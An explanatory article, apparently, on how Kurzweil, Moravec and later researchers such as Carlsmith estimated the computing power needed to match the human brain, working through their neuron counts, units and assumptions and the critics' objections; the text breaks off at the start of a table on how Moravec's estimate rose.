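# How much computing power would it take to match the human neocortex? The estimates of Kurzweil and Moravec and what they depend on

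## What an estimate of the brain's computing power measures

An estimate of the brain's computing power is the number of elementary operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. People have made such estimates almost since the first computers, including the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958. The two classic estimates, by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on technology, are both about 10^14, or a hundred trillion, operations per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec scaled up the computing needed to do the work of the retina. In 2012, Kurzweil multiplied the number of "pattern recognizers" that he believes make up the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, by the computing each one requires.

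Forecasters wanted an estimate of the brain's computing power so they could predict when humanlike machines would arrive. Moravec thought such machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He extrapolated from a century of falling computer prices and projected that 10^14 operations per second would sell for that much in the 2020s. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was also meant to inform forecasts of AI.

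### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them along a longer fibre, the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. The axon branches at its far end and meets other cells at synapses, junctions with a very narrow gap. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. The size of this effect, which neuroscientists summarise as the synapse's weight, changes with the past activity of both cells, and this is one of the main ways a brain learns. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second.

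Most estimates of the brain's computing power start from neurons, synapses and spikes, because neuroscientists know best how to count these. But the brain also has other kinds of signalling, including chemicals that spread through whole regions and direct electrical contacts between cells.

The usual count of about 86 billion neurons in the whole brain comes from Azevedo and colleagues (2009), and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still uses it. Some 16 billion of these neurons are in the cerebral cortex, of which the neocortex is by far the largest part in humans. Another 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and the rest of the brain has fewer than a billion. The neocortex has under a fifth of the brain's neurons but about 80 percent of its mass, if the wiring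 beneath it is included. Scaling an estimate for the neocortex up to the whole brain by neuron count therefore gives a figure roughly four times as large as scaling it by mass.

The neuron counts are less certain than their familiarity suggests. According to Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the figure of 86 billion comes from four brains, all from men aged between 50 and 71. He reconstructed the individual counts from the published statistics and found that they range from about 79 to 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he could find used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Goriely found no clear study behind the round figure of 100 billion in older texts, including Moravec's.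 Counts for the cortex are just as uncertain. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares the figure of 16 billion with three studies whose averages are 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, with individual brains differing by 100 percent or more within each study.

The range for synapses is wider. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15) for the whole brain. They consider the most precise available figure to be one for the neocortex alone, 164 trillion plus or minus 17 percent. If that figure is right, the bottom of the whole-brain range is too low. The neocortex figure also implies about 10,000 synapses per cortical neuron.

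Firing rates are harder to estimate because the human recordings come mostly from patients in clinical care and cover only a small sample of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report typical baseline averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in the cortex and hippocampus, rising to 10 or 20 in some cortical neurons during a task. In a companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith prefers an average of 0.1 to 1 per second, lower than the rates used in many earlier estimates.

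### Calculations, instructions and FLOP/s

Kurzweil counts calculations per second (cps), a loose tally of basic arithmetic steps. Moravec uses MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain equals 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary command to a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Engineers who build modern AI hardware use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format much like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computing and FLOP/s measures speed, a difference that matters when discussing training.

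These units convert into one another only roughly. Many of a program's instructions fetch data or keep track of the program's place, so a million instructions may contain far fewer than a million arithmetic operations, while a single instruction on a graphics chip can start many multiplications at once. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a roadmap for simulating whole brains, argued in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design, and that it is unclear how much the rating means for comparing things as different as a computer and a brain. Moravec answered that he used MIPS as "a convenient common notation", and that the test suites behind his numbers usually agreed to better than a factor of two. This addresses Sandberg's point about test programs better than his point about brains. Sandberg concluded that MIPS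 would have to do because there was nothing better, and that the estimates would be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

This is why researchers usually give their results as powers of ten. In this literature, 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 count as the same answer, while an estimate of 10^17 would be a disagreement. Goriely's criticism of the 86 billion neuron figure is fair, but it matters little at this level of precision, because replacing 86 billion with 61 billion or 99 billion changes the final estimate by less than a factor of two.

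All three units measure speed, but not memory or the rate at which data can travel between memory and processor. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough of both, and warns that his figures therefore cannot show which actual machines would be adequate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that modelling a mouse brain cell by cell, with simplified neurons, would take about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top-end AI chip of 2025 was fast enough but had only 288 gigabytes of memory.

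### The formula behind the estimates

Nearly every estimate, whatever its author's view of the brain, has the same form:

number of units × updates per second × operations per update

Suppose an animal has 1,000 neurons with 100 synapses each, and every neuron fires five times per second. An estimate that takes the synapse as its unit might count two operations for each spike that arrives at a synapse, one to multiply by the synapse's weight and one to add the result to the receiving cell's running total. The animal has 100,000 synapses, so the estimate is 100,000 × 5 × 2, or a million operations per second (1 MIPS).

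If the exact timing of spikes matters, and a faithful model must refresh every synapse a thousand times per second whether or not a spike has arrived, the same animal needs 100,000 × 1,000 × 2, or 200 million, operations per second. If instead neurons work in groups of 100, and a program of 1,000 operations, run ten times per second, can do whatever a group does, the animal's ten groups need only 100,000 operations per second. These two estimates for the same animal differ by a factor of 2,000.

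Real estimates differ for the same reasons. With the synapse as the unit, Carlsmith's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second give 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second, and he then has to decide how much computation to assign to each arrival. Kurzweil's unit is a group of about 100 neurons, and Moravec's is, in effect, a piece of brain the size of a retina. The formula fits two of the four methods Carlsmith distinguishes, adding up the brain's mechanisms and scaling up from one understood part. The other two are based on the brain's energy supply and its internal communications.

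The evidence is better for some of the three factors than for others. Anatomists can count units, given enough tissue, and physiologists can at least sample the rates. No instrument can measure the operations per update, because that number depends on how much of the activity inside a unit matters to the result, which in turn depends on what the estimator is trying to reproduce.

### Three things that "emulate" can mean

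"Emulating the brain" can mean at least three projects, which need very different amounts of computing power. The first is to build a machine that turns the same kinds of input into output as good as the brain's, by any method. This is called functional equivalence. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it, and taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average referee would. The second is to model the brain's cells, so that the machine gets its results in the way a brain does. The third and most demanding is to copy a particular person's brain, including their memories and character, which is the usual aim of whole brain emulation.

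Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of detail, and a simulation as one that merely matches the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By these definitions, Kurzweil and Moravec are aiming for a simulation, even though Kurzweil uses the verb "emulate".

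Kurzweil and Moravec were probably both estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's function, rather than to simulate its neurons in detail. Carlsmith looked for an explicit statement and found some support for this reading, but thought it not entirely clear what they had in mind. Moravec's own text supports it more strongly. He divides his 10^14 instructions per second by 100 billion neurons, gets 1,000 instructions per second for each, and remarks that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that "imitate the aggregate function of thousand-neuron assemblies". When Sandberg proposed counting spikes instead, Moravec replied that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". In 2005, Kurzweil gave a separate and much larger number for a simulation faithful enough to capture a personality. Carlsmith reports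 it as an upper bound of 10^19 calculations per second, 100,000 times the figure for the neocortex's function.

Modelling each of a mouse brain's 70 million neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s. Moravec estimates that the same computing power could do everything a human brain does, even though a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons. Both figures can be right, because the first is for modelling individual neurons and the second is for matching what the brain does.

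A functional figure is an amount of computing power that would be enough to match the brain, though less might also do. Carlsmith compares the estimator to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only one old bridge to study. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough for a new one, but a more efficient design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, it has no equivalent number of bricks until one specifies which of its properties the new bridge must share. The brain is like the steel bridge because it does not run on floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith's question also concerns only inputs and outputs, so the operation count would be the same whether or not a machine that matched them was conscious.

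### Running a system and training it

Modern AI systems acquire their abilities through training, in which a program processes huge numbers of examples and adjusts its internal settings a little after each batch. Running the finished system takes far less computation. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network from 2015, which uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A computer working at 10^14 FLOP/s would take a ten-thousandth of a second to classify the picture and more than a day to do the training. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind, played nearly five million games against itself during training.

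Kurzweil and Moravec's figure of 10^14 is the speed at which a machine would have to work once somebody had found the right software. It doesn't include the computing needed to find that software. Carlsmith's purpose was different, because Open Philanthropy wanted a figure for running a brain-like system mainly as an input to a separate estimate of how much computing it would take to train one.

Moravec had seen the distinction in 1998 and thought it favoured robots over animals, because an animal has to learn everything for itself, whereas a robot can copy what another machine has learned. He imagined large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit inside a robot, doing the learning once and passing the result to every robot sold. For a robot with his figure of 100 million MIPS on board, the factory computer would run at about 10^17 instructions per second.

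## Kurzweil's count of pattern recognizers

Kurzweil's estimate for the neocortex is the product of three numbers. He counts 300 million pattern recognizers, which are groups of about 100 neurons that each learn to detect one pattern. He assumes that each recognizer runs about 100 processing cycles per second, and that a computer would need about 3,000 calculations to reproduce one cycle. The product is 9 × 10^13 calculations per second, which he rounds to 10^14.

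The calculation appears in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), where Kurzweil presents his pattern recognition theory of mind. According to the theory, the neocortex repeats one simple mechanism hundreds of millions of times, and the variety of human thought comes from the connections between the copies. Kurzweil bases the count of recognizers mostly on anatomy but offers much less support for the 3,000 calculations.

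### Three hundred million recognizers

In 1978 the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex repeats a single circuit, and he suggested that the repeating unit was the cortical column, a small plug of tissue running through the depth of the sheet. Kurzweil takes a column to be about two millimetres high and half a millimetre wide, with about 60,000 neurons in it. He puts the number of columns in a human neocortex at about half a million:

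500,000 columns × 60,000 neurons = 30 billion neurons

30 billion neurons ÷ 100 neurons per recognizer = 300 million recognizers

The recognizer is Kurzweil's addition to Mountcastle's scheme, and each column would contain about 600 of them. Anatomists can't count recognizers under a microscope, because the neurons of neighbouring ones interweave and leave no visible boundaries. Kurzweil describes 100 neurons per recognizer as a rough estimate. His figure of 30 billion neurons is also nearly twice the usual count of 16 billion for the cortex.

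Kurzweil's estimate uses the same number of calculations per cycle for all 300 million recognizers, which assumes that they are much alike. "Neocortex is neocortex", Kurzweil told a journalist in O'Keefe's *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), adding that this ran against much of neuroscience, which assigns different algorithms to different regions. His main evidence is that one region can take over another's work. In people blind from birth, an area at the back of the brain that normally detects edges and shading helps to process language instead. Kurzweil accepts that a region can take on new work only by giving up some of its copies of the patterns it already holds, which makes it worse at its old job.

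The recognizers must also stay alike after a lifetime of learning. For evidence of this, Kurzweil relies on Henry Markram, a Swiss neuroscientist who searched the mammalian neocortex for groups of neurons that experience had wired together. Markram instead found groups whose wiring was highly predictable, and he compared them to Lego blocks. Laub's *Book Review* (2012) quotes Kurzweil's conclusion that genes largely fix the wiring and synaptic strengths inside each recognizer, while learning changes the connections between recognizers. If that is right, one program could simulate every recognizer, and two people's brains would differ mainly in how their recognizers are connected.

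Kurzweil checks the figure of 300 million by estimating how much a person knows. He estimates that an expert has mastered about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in their own field. Forte Labs' *A Pattern Recognition Theory of Mind*, a summary of the book, gives the same number for the chess positions that the world champion Garry Kasparov had mastered, though in 1992 Kurzweil estimated that a chess master knew 50,000. He thinks the neocortex holds about 100 copies of a typical pattern, so the expert's 100,000 chunks would occupy 10 million recognizers. He then adds the broader professional knowledge that expertise depends on, and everyday knowledge, which he believes is larger still. This brings the total to the low hundreds of millions.

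This is weak support, because the 10 million for expertise is the only part that starts from a count, and it makes up about 3 percent of the 300 million. Most of the rest depends on Kurzweil's judgement of how much more everyday knowledge there is. The factor of 100 for redundancy is also a judgement, and a computer might not need it, since one of his reasons for it is that neural circuits are unreliable, which is much less true of digital ones. He still expects a digital neocortex to need many copies. Kurzweil's *How to Make a Mind* (2013), an extract from the book, explains that redundant copies help a system to recognise a pattern in a different form. He would limit the number of copies only for very common, simple patterns, to save memory.

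### What a recognizer does in one cycle

Suppose someone is reading the printed word APPLE. Low-level recognizers detect strokes, such as the crossbar of the A. Their outputs feed recognizers for letters, whose outputs feed a recognizer for the word. If its inputs are strong enough, the word recognizer fires and sends its output to recognizers for phrases and ideas that involve apples. The hierarchy lies entirely in the connections, and the recognizers for strokes, words and ideas sit side by side in the same thin sheet of cortex.

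For each input, a recognizer stores a weight, which sets how much the input matters to the pattern, along with the input's expected size and how much that size usually varies. In speech, size can mean duration: the "p" in "apple" is always brief, but a speaker can draw out the first vowel, so the vowel needs a higher variability setting. In each cycle, the recognizer combines its inputs using these settings and fires if the total passes a threshold.

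Signals from higher levels change a recognizer's threshold. Once A, P, P and L have arrived, the recognizer for APPLE sends an "expected" signal down to the recognizer for E. This lowers the E recognizer's threshold, so even a smudged E will set it off. Inhibitory signals raise the threshold. Forte Labs gives the example of a man who knows that his wife is in Europe. He can still recognise her in the queue at his local supermarket, but he needs more evidence than usual.

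The nearest thing to this in software, according to Kurzweil, is the hierarchical hidden Markov model. He and his team developed the technique for speech recognition in the 1980s and 1990s, work that even a hostile review of the book, *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* in Prospect, gives him credit for. A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves through a series of states that nobody can observe directly. When a person says a word, the states are the successive sounds of the word, and the observer has only a noisy recording. The model contains two sets of probabilities. One set gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state at the next time step, and the other gives the chance that a state will produce a particular observation. For any proposed sequence of states,

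probability of the sequence and the recording = the product, over all time steps, of (chance of moving into the state) × (chance that the state produces what the microphone recorded)

To recognise a word, the program looks for the most probable sequence of states. At each time step it keeps only the best sequence ending in each state and then extends those at the next step, so it doesn't have to try every sequence. The work per step therefore depends on the number of states and the number of moves leading into each. In the hierarchical version, a state can itself be a complete model, so that a state in the model of a sentence is the model of a word, and a state in the model of a word is the model of a sound.

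Kurzweil says the mathematics of these models is very similar to what goes on in the neocortex. He would set their parameters with genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a design, keep the best performers and combine them to make the next batch.

### Where 3,000 calculations could come from

Kurzweil does not break down the 3,000 calculations per cycle, and says only that most simulations need a fraction of that number. The illustration below, which is not his own, counts the operations for a recognizer with eight inputs, the average he assumes elsewhere in the book.

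Let x be the strength of an input, s its observed size, w its weight, m its expected size and v its variability. A simple recognizer could work out

w × (x − ((s − m) ÷ v)²)

for each input and add up the eight results. A strong input raises the total, and an input of the wrong size lowers it, by less if its size normally varies a lot. Suppose the recognizer also receives eight "expected" signals and eight inhibitory ones, each with a weight of its own.

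| Step in one cycle | Operations |
|---|---|
| Find how far each input's size is from the expected size, divide by the variability, and square (3 × 8) | 24 |
| Subtract this from the input's strength, multiply by the weight, and add to the total (3 × 8) | 24 |
| Multiply each signal from above by its weight and use it to adjust the threshold (2 × 16) | 32 |
| Compare the total with the threshold | 1 |
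| Total | 81 |

At 81 operations per cycle, 300 million recognizers would need about 2.4 × 10^12 calculations per second, nearly forty times less than Kurzweil's figure.

The simple recognizer takes the size of each input as given, but continuous speech has no marks between sounds, so a program has to find the boundaries itself. If it works in steps of a hundredth of a second and tries every length up to half a second for each of the eight inputs, it has 400 candidates to check. Each candidate needs the six operations per input in the first two rows of the table, one more to fetch the best score for the inputs before it, and one to check whether the result beats the best so far. The total is 3,200 operations, slightly more than the 3,000 Kurzweil allows. A programmer could cut it to 2,400 by calculating the penalties for wrong sizes once and storing them. Without any search, the simple recognizer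 would need about 500 inputs to reach 3,000 operations.

The figure of 3,000 is therefore reasonable for a small piece of speech-recognition software, and higher than needed for something simpler. It is right for the neocortex only if 100 neurons do about as much work as that software, and the amount of computation the software needs doesn't show how much work the neurons do.

Kurzweil's 100 cycles per second is a round figure for the brain's working speed. Speech recognizers commonly run at the same rate, since they usually cut sound into steps of a hundredth of a second. Forte Labs reports that a signal takes between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a second to climb one level of the hierarchy, and that recognizing a face can take a second. At 100 cycles per second, a recognizer would thus go through about three to thirty cycles before passing a result upward. That fits the way speech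 software works, since its answer becomes more certain as more sound comes in.

### Twenty billion bytes

Kurzweil's estimate of memory is more detailed than his estimate of speed. He allows 72 bytes per recognizer. The address of one of 300 million recognizers fits into four bytes, so the addresses of eight inputs take 32 bytes. Their one-byte weights take eight more, and the addresses for connections in the other direction take another 32. The total for 300 million recognizers is 21.6 billion bytes, which he rounds to 20 billion. In the question-and-answer page he wrote to accompany *How to Create a Mind*, he notes that personal computers of the time could already hold that much.

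Kurzweil's 72 bytes per recognizer leave out the expected sizes and variabilities that his own description of a recognizer includes. Adding them at a byte each would raise the total only to about 26 billion bytes. The assumption of eight inputs matters much more. Kurzweil's 1992 magazine column *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* put the brain's memory at 10^14 values, one for each synapse, which is 5,000 times his later figure of 20 billion bytes.

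If the neocortex has 164 trillion synapses, the figure Zanichelli and colleagues consider most precise, each of Kurzweil's recognizers has about 550,000. His 72 bytes per recognizer is then roughly one bit for every thousand synapses. The claim that genes fix the wiring inside a recognizer can't explain much of this reduction, because most of the synapses must come from neurons outside it. A cortical neuron has about 10,000 synapses. Even if each neuron in a group of 100 received ten synapses from every other member, fewer than 1,000 of its synapses would come from within the group. The connections from outside are the ones Kurzweil believes change with learning.

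Redundancy explains part of the gap. If a hundred recognizers all detect the letter P, the synapses from all of them carry a single input to the recognizer for APPLE. But Kurzweil still has to assume that hundreds of thousands of outside synapses carry only about eight different inputs and a similar number of signals from above. If they carry more separate information than that, his estimates of the memory and the 3,000 calculations are both too low.

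### Why a region might be simpler than a neuron

Kurzweil defends such a drastic simplification by arguing that a model can get simpler as the thing it describes gets bigger. In his view, a single neuron is more complex than the overall structure of the neocortex. He compares the neocortex to a forest, where describing every branch of every tree would be endless, but the whole follows a few patterns with random variation. In his more exact example from engineering, the equations for one real transistor are complicated, but a few formulas can describe a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers, because reproducing its function doesn't require modeling the physics of its parts.

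Kurzweil also infers from the size of the genome that the brain's design must consist largely of repetition. He calculates that human DNA, which has to specify the whole body, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. This is far too little to specify 100 trillion connections one by one. He had already used this argument in 2011, in *Kurzweil responds*, against Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who had written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves that the brain's complexity would slow attempts to understand it.

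The multiplying circuit is simple to describe because engineers chose designs in which the quirks of individual transistors don't affect the answer. Evolution didn't have to separate the behavior of a group of neurons from the details inside each one, so those details may affect what the group does. The circuit shows that a large system can be simpler to model than its parts, but it doesn't show whether the neocortex is such a system.

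The genome argument has a different weakness. It is about the length of the neocortex's design, but the estimate is about the computing power needed to run that design. The Mandelbrot set, one of Kurzweil's own examples, is an endlessly intricate shape that comes from a formula six characters long. To draw it, a computer has to apply the formula repeatedly at every point, and the computation needed grows without limit as the picture gets more detailed. A simple design for the neocortex would likewise mean a short program, but that program might still need a lot of computing power to run.

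### From 2 × 10^16 to 10^14

Kurzweil had started from a much higher figure. In the 1992 column he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and assumed that every connection performs about 200 computations per second:

100 trillion connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

He was still using this number around 2001, when he said in *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, that the human brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second.

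In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used computer models of particular brain regions to estimate the computing power of the whole brain. A model of the circuits that locate sounds needed about 10^11 calculations per second. He estimated that these circuits contain about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which gave 10^14 for the whole brain. A model of a patch of the cerebellum with 10,000 neurons needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that came to 10^15. The method resembles Moravec's extrapolation from the retina, and Kurzweil cited Moravec's estimate of 10^14 in support.

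Kurzweil settled on a range of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second and used the top of it to be cautious. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) recounts that he got his separate figure of 10^19, for copying a brain in detail, by assuming 10^16 synaptic events per second at 1,000 calculations each. He argued that 10^16 would be enough for functional equivalence, because modeling a whole region takes far less computing than simulating its individual components.

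In 2012, Kurzweil's count of pattern recognizers brought his estimate back to the bottom of the range. On his question-and-answer page, he describes 10^14 as the figure he had already derived in 2005. He reissued the page in 2022 as *A conversation on creating a mind*, with the number unchanged.

Between 1992 and 2012, Kurzweil's estimate fell by a factor of about 200. Some of the drop comes from counting fewer neurons, since the earlier figure covers 100 billion in the whole brain and the later one covers 30 billion in the neocortex. The estimate for each neuron also fell, from 200,000 calculations per second to 3,000. Halving the rate from 200 steps per second to 100 accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of 33 comes from replacing each neuron's 1,000 connections, at one calculation each, with its share of a recognizer, a hundredth of the whole, which takes 30 calculations.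 Most of the fall therefore comes from the new unit, so the lower figure depends on how good the theory behind the recognizers is.

### Objections to the theory

Reviewers of the book wrote much more about the theory than about the arithmetic. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote in *The New Yorker* in November 2012 that only the theory's name was new. He traced the idea to the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and to Jeff Hawkins, an inventor who had proposed that every region of the cortex runs the same learning algorithm. Marcus also thought that such a theory needed support from a working computer model. He pointed out that programmers had already built many hierarchical pattern recognizers, and that these worked poorly outside narrow tasks such as reading handwritten digits.

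Kurzweil's question-and-answer page attributes the poor results to the limits of most AI programs, which ran on hardware far weaker than the best supercomputers, had hierarchies largely fixed in advance by their designers, and received too little education. Layered neural networks that learn their own hierarchies from enormous amounts of data now far outperform anything Marcus could have had in mind, which supports Kurzweil's explanation. But their success is little help in judging the 3,000 calculations, because the book was dismissive of neural networks and preferred hidden Markov models. Programs closer to Kurzweil's scheme also exist, at a much smaller scale. *Recognition of the Driving Style in Vehicle Drivers* describes one called Ar2p, which uses layers of recognition modules to classify how people drive.

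The philosopher Colin McGinn, writing in *The New York Review of Books* in March 2013, objected that pattern recognition belongs to perception, and that emotion, imagination, reasoning and mood are something else. The estimate could still hold if the groups of 100 neurons that don't recognise patterns do work that takes about as much computing power to reproduce. If McGinn is right, however, the computing power needed to recognise patterns is a poor guide to how much the rest would take.

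A letter to *The New York Review of Books* about McGinn's review raised a more damaging point for the estimate, arguing that brains and computers may both recognise patterns but do so in different ways. This difference alone would not be a problem, because functional equivalence allows a machine to use any method that works. But Kurzweil takes the number of units from the brain, while his only basis for the computation each unit needs is what simulations use. If the brain's method is different, there is no reason for software to need 300 million units, and the product of the two figures describes neither the brain nor the program.

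Bertrand du Castel's *Pattern Activation/Recognition Theory of Mind* (2015) accepts the idea of a single mechanism but finds that Kurzweil doesn't stick to it. Kurzweil's design for an artificial mind adds a module that checks ideas for consistency and another that looks for metaphors to help with open questions. It also organises the recognizers using linear programming, a mathematical method for dividing up limited resources. The 9 × 10^13 calculations include none of this. Leaving out the consistency checker is fair in an estimate of human ability, since Kurzweil says that people have no such facility and can comfortably hold contradictory beliefs. But the estimate should include linear programming, because he believes that the brain uses it, though it probably adds few calculations if the allocation changes only slowly.

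Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, told *MIT Technology Review* in February 2013 that the brain is not computable and that no engineering can reproduce it, because its most important features come from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. If he is right, no number of calculations per second would be enough. But unpredictability is a weak argument for that conclusion. Computers simulate the weather every day, even though they can't forecast it for a particular afternoon next month. Similarly, a machine could do a person's work equally well without being able to predict that person's next thought.

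## Moravec's extrapolation from the retina

Moravec's estimate doesn't depend on a theory of the neocortex. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because anatomists understood its wiring unusually well and engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. He worked out how fast a computer would have to run to do the retina's work, then multiplied by the size of the brain relative to the retina:

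1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

Kurzweil had no neural evidence for the 3,000 calculations he assigned to each recognizer. Moravec's 1,000 MIPS is better supported, because it comes from software that does roughly what a known piece of neural tissue does. The factor of 100,000 by which he multiplies it is much less well supported.

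### What the retina does

The human retina is transparent, as thin as paper, and contains about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Moravec describes how they connect in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), a chapter from his book on robots. Light-sensitive cells respond to the image from the lens and pass signals to narrow bipolar cells and to horizontal cells, which spread sideways over a wide area. Amacrine cells link these cells to one another, and ganglion cells form the last layer. About a million ganglion cell axons form the optic nerve, which runs to regions deep in the brain.

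Each axon signals differences in brightness in one small patch of the image, either between neighbouring places, which mark an edge, or between one moment and the next, which mark motion. The retina can find an edge by comparing the average brightness of a narrow area with that of a wider area around it. The two averages are nearly equal on a blank wall but very different at the border of a shadow. Moravec counts each axon's signal as one detection per image and assumes that the retina processes about ten images per second, which makes 10 million detections per second.

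A computer can find edges in the same way, by subtracting the average of the surrounding points from the point itself. Suppose a program averages over a square of 25 points. For each point it works out an address, fetches the value and adds it to a total, which takes three instructions per point, or 75 in all. Dividing the total, subtracting, comparing the result with a threshold, storing the answer and moving on to the next point might take another 20 or so. This breakdown is only an illustration, but its total of about 95 is close to Moravec's 100.

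Moravec trusted the figure because he had spent much of his career writing programs that let robots see. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), an essay from his time at Stanford, he timed an operation of this kind on the PDP-10, the computer that most AI laboratories then used. Carefully hand-written code took at least 10 seconds to subtract the local average from every point of a picture 256 points square. The machine ran about a million instructions per second, so the code used roughly 150 instructions per point. By 1998 he also knew that vision programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Rough three-dimensional vision, which he worked on himself, needed about 1,000 MIPS, the same as his figure for the retina.

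The figure of 100 instructions per detection is a rough estimate, and a detection could be done with fewer. A program that keeps running totals as it moves across the picture doesn't have to add up all 25 points each time, and might need only 20 instructions. But Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, wrote that a well-written detection takes "a few hundred" instructions. He still valued the retina at just over 1,000 MIPS, although 10 million detections per second at 300 instructions each would need 3,000 MIPS. The retina also does more than detect edges and motion, so a program that reproduced all of its output would need more instructions.

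The rate of ten images per second is also open to dispute. Moravec justified it in his 1976 essay by saying that special detectors handle faster flicker. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), with about 100 additions per ganglion cell, but he assumed that each cell repeats them 100 times per second. This gives 10^10 operations per second for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure. Their agreement on 100 operations is weak confirmation, because Merkle got his numbers privately from Tom Binford, a vision researcher whom Moravec had thanked for help in 1976.

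### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec takes the volume of the human brain as 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. This ratio doesn't quite fit his dimensions for the retina, which he describes as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, making the brain 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to reach 100,000, the retina would have to be only five or six millimetres across.

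Within a few years Moravec had revised the dimensions, taking the retina to be two centimetres across and counting only the tenth of a millimetre of its thickness that contains image-processing circuitry. He put the weight of this circuitry at 0.02 grams, which makes a 1,500-gram brain 75,000 times as heavy. The retina's 1,000 MIPS is then equivalent to 50,000 MIPS per gram of neural tissue. At that rate the brain would need 75 million MIPS, which Moravec describes as "almost 100 million".

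The new retina is wider and thinner than the old one, so the total barely changed, but leaving out the light-sensing cells matters a good deal. With them included, the retina is a disc two centimetres across and half a millimetre thick, with a volume of about 0.16 cubic centimetres. The brain is only about 10,000 times as large, which would lower the estimate to 10^13. Leaving the cells out is reasonable, because a robot's camera does their job. But the same reasoning would also exclude the brain's long-distance wiring, which makes up a large part of its weight, and Moravec counted all 1,500 grams of the brain.

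Scaling by volume or weight also builds in an assumption about neurons:

1,000 MIPS ÷ 100 million neurons in the retina = 10 instructions per second for each neuron

100 million MIPS ÷ 100 billion neurons in the brain = 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron

The estimate therefore assumes that a typical brain neuron does a hundred times as much computation as a retinal one. Moravec's reason, given in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), is that brain neurons tend to be much larger.

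Scaling by size has some justification, because a larger neuron has room for more synapses, and combining the signals that arrive at synapses is much of what neurons do. Scaling by neuron count would also give enormous weight to the cerebellum, which has a very large number of neurons, most of them tiny. But a neuron can be large simply because it has a long axon, which adds volume without adding much computation. The factor of 100 assumes that computation increases in proportion to size, and nothing in the retina calculation shows that it does.

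In an essay published by Edge, Moravec explained that his estimate assumes an emulation "at the scale of image edge detectors", with a few hundred thousand calculations per second doing the job of a few hundred neurons. By his own figures, edge detectors in the retina need far less computation. Each of the million axons has about 100 neurons behind it, and a computer needs only 1,000 instructions per second to do their work. He reaches the few hundred thousand only after scaling up for the size of brain neurons.

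In the same essay, Moravec says that the ten billion neurons of the visual cortex, the part of the neocortex that handles sight, build on the retina's results by judging orientations and colours across the image. He says that vision programs need over 100 calculations for each comparable judgement, and uses this to suggest that neurons elsewhere do about as much computation as those of the visual system. He still scales up from the retina, which may not be a fair sample of the cortex, and he called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

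### How the estimate rose from 10^12 to 10^14

Moravec's 1998 figure was at least his third. His account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* traces a hundredfold rise over about two decades.

| Date | Starting point | Scaled up by | Operations per second |
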